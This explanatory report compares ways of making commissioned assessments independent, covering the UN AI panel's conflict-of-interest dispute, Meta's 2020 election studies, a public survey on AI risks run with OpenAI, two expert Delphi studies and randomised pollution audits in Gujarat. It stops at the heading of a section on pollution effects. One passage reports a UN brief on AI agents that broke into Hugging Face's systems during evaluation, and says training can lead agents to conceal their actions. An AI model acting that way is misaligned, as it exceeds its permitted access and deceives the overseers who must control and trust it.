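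The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues wanted the UN's AI panel to publish its declarations and have a standing committee too, with rules on when a member must step aside. They also asked for pooled funding that no donor could tie to a particular output, and for a clear separation from the secretariat, which belongs to a UN office with its own policy agenda. As they disclosed, Dignum had served on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the outlet that published their proposals had received money from the Omidyar Network.

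The dispute sharpened on 21 September, when the panel released its first thematic brief. The brief was about AI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. In the UN's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said that basic security practices had been overlooked and warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The UN issued the brief in an "advance unedited version". Thematic briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the panel's annual reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

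Four days later, the British newspaper *Byline Times* published an investigation by Ahmed (2026), *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, which charged that the supposedly independent panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the kind of companies it was assessing. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" in response, but Kahl (2026) writes in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN had assessed the members' declarations before nominating them and had agreed on safeguards where necessary, including that members step aside from some matters. Kahl considers this an example of how to manage conflicts well.

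If that account is right, the UN knew about the relevant ties and had dealt with them. But readers cannot judge whether it dealt with them adequately without seeing the declarations and the agreed safeguards. The brief shows no sign of leniency, since it is harsh about OpenAI. As with the donors who fund AI evaluators, it is not obvious which way such a tie would bias the work.

Kahl is concerned that the same few experts hold many posts. Bengio had also chaired a report on AI safety for the British government, and he sits on the advisory board of a British research programme that awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, the non-profit he founded. The government says the board does not help choose which projects receive grants. Kahl alleges no wrongdoing, but argues that each institution checks its own appointment and that there is no evidence that anyone checks how the posts interact. An open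 call with 2,600 applicants does not solve this, because the best-known candidates will tend to win any fair competition.

### When a panel makes a difference

| | Tobacco board | Health Effects Institute | DeepMind Health panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | The companies, at the outset | An independent board | A founder of the company | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
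| Who pays | The companies | The regulator and the industry | The company | Governments and a private fund |
| Who controls the topics | The board for grants, lawyers for special projects | The institute, after hearing both funders | The panel, within one division's work | The panel, within its mandate |
| What followed bad news | Pressure on a researcher | Publication | Publication, then closure in a reorganisation | Publication, so far |

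Who appoints the panel seems to matter less than one might expect. Suleyman picked his reviewers personally, and they still criticised his company in public, because he had given up control over what they published. But only his own wish for critical people guarded against unconscious bias in the panel. In Meta's 2020 election studies, academics chose their own colleagues, but Meta still had to choose the first academics.

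Mixed funding helps when the funders want different results. The Health Effects Institute's funders, the EPA and the vehicle makers, would each have noticed if it had favoured the other. Several tobacco companies paid for CTR, but they all wanted the same results, so having several funders gave no protection. The proposed common fund for AI assessments, paid for by AI companies, would make assessors less dependent on any single company, but it would be more like CTR's funding than the institute's on questions where the whole industry hopes for the same answer. Somebody with the opposite interest would have to share the cost or the control to balance it. Active Site's laboratory trial had some of this balance, because a charity concerned with pandemics paid for it alongside the AI companies' association.

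A panel that controls topics also needs the power to start an inquiry. CTR's board could choose among the applications it received, but it did not make the companies answer the question smokers cared about. DeepMind's reviewers could set their own agenda and did eventually ask about the business model. By then, Google was making the more important decisions, which were outside the reviewers' remit. A panel for AI assessments would need authority over the whole company, or at least a contract that stays in force when a product moves between divisions.

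These four histories cannot show which condition matters most, because the Health Effects Institute met nearly all the conditions at once. It also had an advantage that procedural rules do not provide, because the vehicle makers needed research that the EPA would accept. A lenient study that the agency rejected would have been of little use to them. The tobacco companies needed only to keep smokers unsure, so an eminent board with nothing decisive to report was as useful to them as a favourable finding.

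## Meta's 2020 election studies: outside selection and preregistration together

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook agreed to let outside academics study how its platforms affected voters. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, had faced years of criticism for dividing Americans and failing to stop Russian interference in the 2016 election. Few outsiders would have believed a reassuring answer from its own researchers. Academics chose the research team, and the team fixed its analyses in advance, two rules that earlier cases had mostly tried separately. The project's terms on pay and publication were also stricter than those in most AI assessments.

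### The terms, and the evidence that they held

Facebook (2020) announced the project that August and named its two academic leaders, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. They picked 15 more researchers. Meta had no veto over their choices, as Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues state in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), a later paper from the project.

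Stroud and Tucker chose from a narrower pool than this suggests. They picked the original team partly for its earlier involvement in Social Science One, an organisation where they chaired committees and which Facebook had worked with since 2018 to give academics access to its data. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed the project from inside, told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that one could call such people pre-vetted by Meta, but that some of them were longtime critics of the company.

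Meta paid for recruitment, participants' fees and data collection. It gave the academics no money, including for research assistants or relief from teaching, and they covered such costs with funds from universities and foundations. But they still benefited from the partnership, as Wagner thought they could not have written these papers without it. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, argue that access to data and personal collaboration can create a sense of obligation, much as gifts do.

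The team registered its hypotheses and planned analyses before the studies began, under embargo until the results were released. For an experiment that removed political advertisements from some users' feeds, it registered the plan on 23 September 2020, the day before the removal began. The paper lists small departures from the plan, made mainly because some data turned out to be unavailable.

The lead academic authors had final say over the analysis plan, the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block a result. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the same terms for its experiment. Meta kept a right to review the papers and remove confidential or personal information, a much narrower power than the right of written approval in OpenAI's contracts. Wagner saw many disagreements over methods, and the academics decided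 them.

However, these limits on Meta's objections applied to what the academics published. At the design stage, Meta refused some ideas that raised no privacy or legal problem. Several academics wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarisation, but Meta would not build anything new for the project. The academics could therefore test the effects of leaving Facebook or seeing a simpler feed, but not whether a better feed was possible.

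Most of the evidence for these terms comes from Meta and the academics themselves, and Wagner observed the project at Facebook's invitation. The papers provide some further support, because not all of them are favorable to the company. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, one paper found that liberals and conservatives on Facebook saw largely different political news and that the algorithm contributed to the separation.

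### Replacing the ranked feed

Facebook and Instagram normally use an algorithm to decide which posts a user sees first. Critics have long suspected that this ranking favours divisive posts, and some have proposed going back to a chronological feed, with the newest posts at the top. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested that proposal on both platforms.

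Meta recruited participants by placing a survey invitation at the top of users' feeds. On Facebook, 14.6 million adults in the United States saw it and 193,880 agreed to take part. The team randomly assigned the 75,189 who got through the first surveys to a control group or one of seven other groups, which it used for several experiments. Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, which showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics, ended with 23,377 participants, and the chronological experiment was about the same size. The volunteers in Nyhan and colleagues' sample used Facebook more than the average user, so the researchers weighted the survey answers to match the platform's American users.

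From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the treatment group saw the newest posts first, while the control group kept the ranked feed. The election fell on 3 November. Guess and colleagues tracked what participants saw and did on the platforms and invited them to answer five surveys. The surveys measured issue polarisation (how closely people's opinions follow their party's line), affective polarisation (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other), political knowledge and political participation. The team had predicted that a chronological feed would reduce all four.

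People with the new feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and some of them turned to TikTok and YouTube instead. On Facebook, the share of posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other political side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Uncivil content fell by almost half. But the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, so the algorithm seemed to have been limiting people's exposure to them.

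None of this had a significant effect on either kind of polarisation, or on political knowledge or participation. Nyhan and colleagues also found no measurable effect on attitudes. They could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of their eight main measures, so a large effect over three months is unlikely.

A null result over three months does not rule out that the algorithm polarised people over the previous ten years. Participants' friends kept their ranked feeds, so the algorithm still influenced which posts those friends saw and shared. Wagner added that researchers are probably least likely to see polarisation fall during an election campaign.

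### "Independence by permission"

Wagner published his assessment, "Independence by Permission", in *Science* in 2023, alongside three of the first four papers. He had watched 350 online meetings, interviewed 41 people, and read emails, drafts and the journals' reviews. He judged the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking". But he argued that the project should not be a model for future collaborations, because the academics were independent only where Meta allowed it.

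The academics never held the raw data on individual users. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them analyse such data themselves. This team refused because it wanted no financial tie to Meta, but that made it more dependent on Meta's staff. Meta's researchers ran the analyses while the academics checked the code and watched over a shared screen.

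Meta also supplied many of the studies' categories. Nyhan and colleagues used Facebook's software to estimate whether a user was liberal or conservative, and Facebook's list of sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, addressed to two members of the project, argues that outsiders cannot properly replicate findings that depend on a platform's classifiers. Meta promised to archive de-identified data from the studies at the University of Michigan so other researchers could rerun the analyses, but they would start from records that Meta had already classified.

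Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything, so the academics could miss what they did not know to ask about. One group of academics asked for data on who was connected to whom, but Meta refused. After *Science* accepted their paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data after all. When reminded of the refusal, the researcher explained that another of the project's papers was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta's staff had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

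The order of publication raised a similar doubt. The two sides planned 17 papers, and Meta's researchers recommended starting with the experiments on the platforms, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to find large effects. This order made sense because experiments are quicker to analyse and appeal to leading journals, and the academics agreed to it. Still, most of the first headlines were reassuring for Meta, and the more complicated papers came later.

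Several of the academics told the Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had given them virtually all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research. This is compatible with Wagner's criticism, since people can receive everything they request without knowing what else exists. Others in the project told Times Higher Education that the access had been hugely valuable but that future collaborations should not copy the arrangement. Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg (2023), wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the outsiders had enjoyed "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

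The academics controlled the papers but not how Meta described them. Clegg wrote that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner replied that no serious researcher had claimed they did so alone, and that parts of the statement went beyond the evidence. *Science* also objected to Clegg's interpretation. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out, but waited after Stroud and Tucker protested. In Fortune (2023), Stroud instead emphasised that algorithms were "extremely influential" in what people experienced on the platforms.

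### A comparison group that changed during the experiment

In September 2024, *Science* published *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter by Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) about a problem that neither the papers nor Wagner's assessment had made prominent. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, meant for emergencies, to Facebook's ranked feed around the 2020 election. These changes pushed down news from untrustworthy sources while false claims of voter fraud were spreading. The control group in the chronological feed experiment used the ranked feed, so for part of the experiment Guess and colleagues were comparing the chronological feed with an emergency version of the ranked one.

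Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on views of news articles on Facebook, along with independent ratings of more than a thousand news outlets. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, people saw relatively more news from trustworthy outlets, and the share of news views that went to untrustworthy ones fell by about 24%. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one (equivalently, more than two-thirds higher in the chronological feed). They concluded that the temporary changes could account for a considerable part of this gap.

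A rough estimate of the effect assumes that the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop, affected only the ranked feed, and applied on the 51 of the experiment's 91 days from election day onwards. For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained about 59. Without the changes it would have contained about 68, and the gap would have been 32% instead of 41%. On these assumptions, the algorithm still reduced untrustworthy content, but Guess and colleagues' figure overstated the reduction in normal times.

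Each assumption is open to doubt. Guess and colleagues counted posts from sources with at least two misinformation reports, while Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of whole outlets. Some of the drop might have occurred without Meta's changes, if people turned to established news organisations for election results. But Bagchi and colleagues note that election misinformation may have surged at the time, in which case the changes had an effect larger than 24%.

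The challenge matters less directly for polarisation, which Bagchi and colleagues did not measure. It could still matter, because an ordinary feed might polarise people more than an emergency one, so replacing it might have a larger effect. But Nyhan and colleagues report that the share of like-minded posts in their control group stayed stable throughout, so the emergency measures seem to have had little effect on that share. The first survey after the election also ran from 4 to 18 November, when participants had spent nearly six weeks with the earlier feed and at most about two with the altered one. If most of the changes began around election day, the answers mainly reflect the ordinary algorithm.

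Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that readers should not apply the results to other periods. They stood by their overall conclusions and noted that they had warned in the original paper that a different ranking system might give different results. That warning was fair, but it did not mention the 63 changes. Readers would probably have thought it referred to a hypothetical algorithm, although the real one had changed partway through the study.

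*Science* published an editorial with the letter. The journal's editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, said that the paper did not need a correction but that readers should know about the concerns, especially with another election approaching, according to the Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta said that it had been open with the researchers. Wagner told Thorp that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the team had not discussed them widely, as Courthouse News reported in *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Meta had therefore disclosed that the changes existed, but most of the details, including when each change began and what it did, are still not public.

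### Why preregistration could not catch the change

The registered plan was to compare a chronological feed with the feed that Facebook's algorithm produced. That description remained accurate throughout the experiment, even though the algorithm changed. The problem could therefore arise without the researchers breaking their plan, and comparing the paper with the protocol, as Goldacre's team did with drug trials, would not have revealed it.

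To plan for the change, the academics would have needed to know in September that Meta had emergency measures ready and might switch them on around the election. They could then have arranged to analyse the weeks before and after the change separately. They could also have written a general clause requiring Meta to report every important change to the feed, but they would have had to trust Meta to decide which changes were important, because they could not inspect the algorithm themselves. Keeping the control group on the old feed would have made the comparison cleaner, but it would have withheld a protection against election misinformation from thousands of people.

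In the advertising experiment, by contrast, the researchers could see what Meta had changed. Allcott and colleagues had planned to keep political advertisements out of some users' feeds until December. Meta then unexpectedly removed political advertisements from everyone's feeds starting on 4 November, so the experiment no longer had a comparison group. The team ended its study period on 3 November and explained why in the paper. A change in the order of posts is much harder to notice, because both groups still have full feeds.

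Meta had an obvious reason to introduce the emergency measures, since false claims about the election were spreading, and nothing suggests that it did so to improve the study's results. But Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could change its algorithm to look better if it knew that researchers were studying it. Preregistration does not protect against this and could even help such a company. Meta's researchers helped design these studies, so they knew what the team would measure and when, but the academics had no comparable plan for what Meta would do with its algorithm.

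Drug companies have less of this power, because other scientists can obtain a drug once it is on sale and run their own trials. Heiss and Freiling call the platforms' exclusive control over data unusual for this reason. An AI company has similar control when outsiders test a model through its ordinary interface, because it can change the filters or hidden instructions between tests. An assessor would need a fixed version of the whole system, or a reliable record of every change, to know that two results concern the same product.

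Even a complete record would not show which version of a feed is typical. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) followed 40 news organisations and found that reactions to their Facebook posts fell by 78% over those years, while reactions to other kinds of pages rose. A perfectly controlled experiment in 2020 would therefore have measured a feed that Meta soon replaced.

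Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major changes to their algorithms and let independent researchers audit them. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers internal data, including information about how their algorithms select content. Heiss and Freiling report that many platforms have so far interpreted the law too narrowly and rejected or delayed researchers' applications without a clear reason.

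## Letting participants add options: a public survey on AI risks and two expert panels

Several academics on the Meta project wanted to test new features meant to reduce polarisation, but Meta would not build them, so nobody studied whether they worked. Letting participants add options should make it harder for an organiser to leave something out. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which develops ways for the public to influence new technology, tried this by asking 1,000 Americans a question about AI risks.

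### OpenAI as a "committed audience"

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) recruited a sample that matched the US population on age, gender, income and region, and told participants that the survey would inform decisions at leading AI labs. According to CIP's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant joining a discussion with some of the participants, considering the findings and responding to them. OpenAI also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users.

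CIP thanked One Project, a funder, for supporting the work and mentioned no payment from OpenAI. It also thanked OpenAI staff for helping with the survey, especially Lama Ahmad, who later co-wrote OpenAI's paper on outside red-teaming. As far as the published record shows, OpenAI was a partner rather than a paying client, but it had the same stake in the answers as any commissioner.

The partners wanted results that a company could use, so CIP looked for risks that researchers could turn into model evaluations. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023), published on OpenAI's own forum, reports that Ahmad called evaluations "actionable and important for AI companies". In a talk hosted by OpenAI, *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (OpenAI, 2023), CIP's co-founder Divya Siddarth said that organisers of such a process should know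 which decision they want to affect, whom to involve, what to ask and how to reach people. The participants had no part in those choices. CIP asked them all what they wanted to "make sure" of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public".

### Voting on pairs

CIP ran the survey on All Our Ideas, a free website described in *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012). The organiser writes one question and some starting statements. The website shows a respondent two statements, and she picks one or answers "I can't decide". She can continue with new pairs for as long as she likes, and at any point she can write a statement of her own. If the organiser approves it, later respondents vote on it. In an ordinary survey, only the researchers see what someone writes in the "other" box.

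Salganik and Levy cite an experiment on how strongly a list of options can steer people's answers. Researchers asked people what they valued in a job. When given five options, almost everyone chose one of them, but when given no list, nearly 60% gave an answer that was not among the five.

The website calculates a score from a statement's wins (w) and losses (l):

score = 100 × (w + 1) / (w + l + 2)

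Each statement's score estimates how often it would beat another one picked at random. A new statement starts at 50, and one with 30 wins and 10 losses scores 74. Every vote counts equally, so someone who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of someone who votes once. This means the votes may not have represented the country, even though CIP's participants did. The formula also gives a win over an unpopular statement the same weight as a win over a popular one. Salganik and Levy built a slower statistical model that corrects both faults. In the two surveys where they compared the methods, the scores had a correlation of about 0.95, so the simple formula probably ranks statements in roughly the right order.

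### What participants added

CIP wrote 92 of the 136 statements in its final pool, and participants wrote the other 44. The five highest-scoring statements all came from participants, which would happen about once in 330 times if authorship did not affect rank. Participants' contributions had also done well in two earlier surveys that Salganik and Levy studied, one for New York City's sustainability plan and one on education for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

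| Survey | Starting statements | Participants submitted | Organisers admitted | Participants' share of the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2010–11 | 25 | 464 | 244 | 8 of the top 10 |
| OECD, 2010 | 60 | 534 | 231 | 7 of the top 10 |
| AI risks, 2023 | 92 | Not reported | 44 | All of the top 5 |

In the two earlier surveys, participants' ideas scored lower on average than the organisers'. But participants contributed many more ideas, and the scores of those ideas varied more, so they filled both ends of the ranking. The number of participants' ideas cannot explain the result of the AI survey, because participants wrote only a third of the ideas in that survey.

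This may be partly because participants' statements were broader. CIP had written each of its own to describe something a researcher could evaluate, for example that a model "does not pretend to be human". Hardly anyone objects to AI that "is used to help (not hurt) people", so that participant statement, which scored 64, would probably outrank most narrower concerns. The third-placed statement combined fact-checking, hate speech, planned violence and harmful questions. Such statements show what people care about, but a company can't use them to decide which test to run first.

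The top statement, with a score of 67, was more specific: people should fully understand these systems, and over-reliance on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". The second, at 66, was a request for "sufficient regulations", which leaves everyone to decide for themselves how much regulation is sufficient. CIP's conclusion that people want regulation is fair but incomplete, since a statement that AI should be regulated like nuclear weapons scored only 35, third from the bottom.

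CIP then sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, public understanding and governance scored higher on average than any category of specific risk. As a result, CIP went beyond its original question about evaluations. Besides tests for over-reliance, it recommended that companies monitor the effects of released models, show that they enforce their usage rules, share data on how people use the models, explain the technology better and set up forums for public input. Citizens Foundation, the group behind the voting platform, concluded in *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) that the public had "expanded" an expert agenda, which seems true of CIP's agenda.

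It is less clear that OpenAI learned of a new risk, since it had already discussed over-reliance in the GPT-4 system card. One popular suggestion in New York, to plug ships into the electricity grid while they are in port, crossed departmental boundaries and had not been on the officials' list. But the top-ranked idea, a ban on fracking (a method of drilling for gas and oil) to protect the city's drinking water, was a blunter version of a goal the officials already had. An organiser can use an open list to learn how much people care about a familiar problem as well as to find a missing one.

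### Popular entries that arrive late

A statement added late may get too few votes to measure its popularity. Suppose a survey starts with 50 statements and will collect 5,000 votes. When 100 votes remain, a participant adds a statement that would win 70% of its comparisons, more than any other. If the website picks pairs at random, the new statement will appear in about 4 of those 100 votes, while each starting statement will have appeared about 200 times by the end of the survey.

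The new statement has a 35% chance of winning no more than two of its four comparisons, in which case it would score 50 or less and look mediocre. If it wins three, it scores 67, but a truly average statement has a 31% chance of doing at least that well, so the organiser can't tell the new statement from an average one.

All Our Ideas uses adaptive sampling to reduce this problem. It favours pairs with few votes by giving each pair a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of votes it has received (with a cap, so that no pair keeps reappearing). In the example, the starting statements form 1,225 pairs with about four votes each, so each pair has a weight of 1/5 and their total weight is 245. The new statement forms 50 pairs with no votes, which have a total weight of 50. The new statement therefore has a 50/295, or about 17%, chance of appearing next, compared with 4% under purely random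 selection.

The new statement would then appear about 16 times in the last 100 votes. The chance that it scores 50 or less would fall from 35% to about 7%, and an average statement would reach 67 only about one time in ten. The new statement's win rate would still have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, compared with about 6 for a starting statement.

Adaptive sampling also can't show new options to people who have already left. Salganik and Levy's model estimates earlier respondents' opinions of these options from those of later respondents, and the estimates are inaccurate if the two groups differ. An organiser could avoid this by closing the list to new options halfway through and asking everyone to vote again.

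CIP's report gives scores without vote counts or margins of error, so readers can't rule out that chance helped some participants' statements. Scores based on few votes vary more and are more likely to land at either end of the ranking. Readers also can't tell whether a good statement added late ended up in the middle.

### What the organisers still controlled

Participants could submit ideas, but the organiser decided which ones to admit. New York's officials admitted 53% of submissions and the OECD admitted 43%, rejecting those they considered inappropriate or duplicates. Much of this filtering is necessary, because ten versions of the same idea would waste votes. But a moderator has to decide when two ideas are the same, and merging a pointed complaint into a vague one changes what people can vote for.

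CIP set its moderation rules in advance, which made it harder to remove a statement just because it was inconvenient. It excluded duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and irrelevant comments, and reworded some confusing entries. It also excluded statements it "could not action on", and gave the example of a participant's view that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL".

This rule removed the answer an AI company would least like to hear. The answer also didn't fit the question, because CIP asked how to make AI safe, which assumed that companies would build it. The exclusion may not have changed the top of the ranking, since the comparison with nuclear weapons did badly. But participants never voted on stopping, so nobody knows how many would have preferred it.

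### Two expert panels with closed lists

Two recent studies, neither commissioned by an AI lab, used the Delphi method to question experts. In a Delphi study, experts give ratings and reasons anonymously. The organisers then show them everyone's reasons and the spread of ratings, and the experts can revise their answers, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and exchanging reasons can clear up disagreements that arise only because experts read a question differently.

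The method could solve the problem of late entries, because organisers can collect new items in the first round and have everyone rate them in later rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, describes no such step. Its 272 experts rated a fixed list of 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025.

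The team invited people from its database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, posted a public form for volunteers and approached professional networks. To qualify, experts needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. They rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than experts in general.

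The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no additional measures. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical, cost-effective measures, five risks remained above 10%. The experts held AI developers and governments most responsible for addressing the risks, and considered users and the public most vulnerable.

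Over-reliance, the public's top concern in CIP's survey, came 20th of 24 risks when the experts rated severity and eighth when they chose the three risks that concerned them most. The two studies asked different people different questions, but the gap between the experts' two rankings suggests that the choice of measure also affects the result. A scale built around deaths, money and damage to institutions may not capture a gradual loss of the ability to think for oneself.

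Some experts criticised the fixed list in their comments. One asked for another category of affected people, such as someone refused a loan because of a biased system, although the existing category of "affected stakeholder" seems to cover this. A more serious problem arose with the welfare of AI systems, one of the 24 risks. None of the scale's ten kinds of harm applied to AI systems, so the team told experts to adapt the column on human rights, which many found difficult. The team left the ratings for this risk out of its main figures and warned readers that the low scores did not mean the risk was unimportant. Experts reported the problem in their comments but had no way to correct the scale during the study.

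In a pilot test, six experts considered $10 billion too low a threshold for a catastrophic loss, and the team raised it to $100 billion. The study's funder, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, also reviewed the design, and two of its staff joined the panel, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports. Saeri and colleagues say that the bank did not influence the data collection, analysis or reporting, but they don't describe what its review involved. The team took its 24 risks from a published classification, which drew on 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks, so readers can check whether any category was left out. Adopting an existing list would be an easy way to protect a commissioned assessment against a company that wants to leave something out, though it would not help with a danger that nobody had yet classified.

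In the other study, RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy to judge 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds in January and February 2025. In its summary, RAND says it presented the categories to the experts. It does not mention the experts adding any, or how it recruited them.

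The experts were not optimistic about most of the measures, and grew more doubtful about their feasibility as the rounds went on. They thought incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards were the most promising, and mandatory audits among the least. These results are hard to apply because the categories are broad. An expert might reject audits by firms that the developer hires but support audits by firms that a public body assigns, and a single rating for "mandatory audits" would hide the difference. If experts could add options, they could rate the two kinds of audit separately.

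### OpenAI's reply

Before the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) published its report, Andresen wrote that the survey would "inform model evaluations and release criteria", as well as standards and regulation. CIP makes the same promise on its *Alignment Assemblies* page. It also arranged a discussion between OpenAI and six participants, whom it chose from the first volunteers after short interviews. One of them described growing dependent on ChatGPT.

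In its written reply at the end of the report, OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation and pointed to existing work, including its grants for experiments in public input and its Red Teaming Network. It said it was committed to research and partnerships in line with the six recommendations, but it did not answer them one by one or name any new test, release criterion or deadline. It was more specific in 2025, when it published which of its reviewers' recommendations on gpt-oss it had rejected and why.

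OpenAI may have used the survey internally, but outsiders cannot check. It did keep its promise, which was only to take part, consider the results and respond. CIP criticized its partner for not enforcing its usage policy, citing judges in several countries who had violated the policy by using ChatGPT to write decisions.

OpenAI later surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and changed the document in response, according to Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*. OpenAI had written the document itself and could edit it at will.

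The 2023 survey publicly recorded that people ranked over-reliance first, so OpenAI could not later claim that nobody had raised it. To get the company to act, CIP would have needed stronger terms at the start. It could have asked OpenAI to commit to either testing the highest-ranked risks that participants added or publishing, by a set date, its reasons for not testing them.

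## Pollution audits in Gujarat: a randomised test of who picks and pays the assessor

Unlike the earlier cases, pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat were the subject of a randomised experiment. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers randomly assigned factories to two groups for two years. Factories in one group went on choosing and paying their auditors, while those in the other had to accept an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random and paid from a central fund. The factory was the commissioner and the auditor was the assessor.

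### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to send a yearly audit to the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired an audit firm, which had to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing a false report.

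Audit prices suggested that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, which could not have paid for all the samples. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly reviewed them.

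### The experiment

The sample was all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly assigned 233 plants to the treatment group. The other 240 carried on as before.

In 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to the plants in the treatment group. In the first year, they paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning the plant. Half of these repeat readings took place within ten days of the audit. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

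Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took back-checks at a sample of control plants. The auditors there did not know about the checks in advance, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could then compare each auditor's reading with one taken at the same spot by someone with no stake in the result. Emissions vary from day to day, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of false reporting, but honest readings should be above the back-checks about as often as below them.

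### Readings just below the limit

The clearest evidence of false reporting came from readings for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney gases, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported most control plants at between 75% and 100% of that limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious.

| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' readings in this range | Back-checks in this range |
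|---|---|---|
| The plant (control) | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers (treatment) | 39% | 14% |

Auditors reported that 7% of the control plants exceeded the limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit but the back-checks did not, which suggests that auditors invented numbers. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or the state had set the limit at a level most plants could just meet, the back-checks would have clustered there too. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges found, probably because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a clean chimney.

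Across all pollutants, auditors of control plants falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The treatment lowered this rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained, as the table shows for particulates.

Many audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 of 34 in the second year. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the researchers assigned it to a plant than when the plant hired it. Changing the terms of the job therefore improved reporting without the need to find more honest auditors.

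### The effect on pollution

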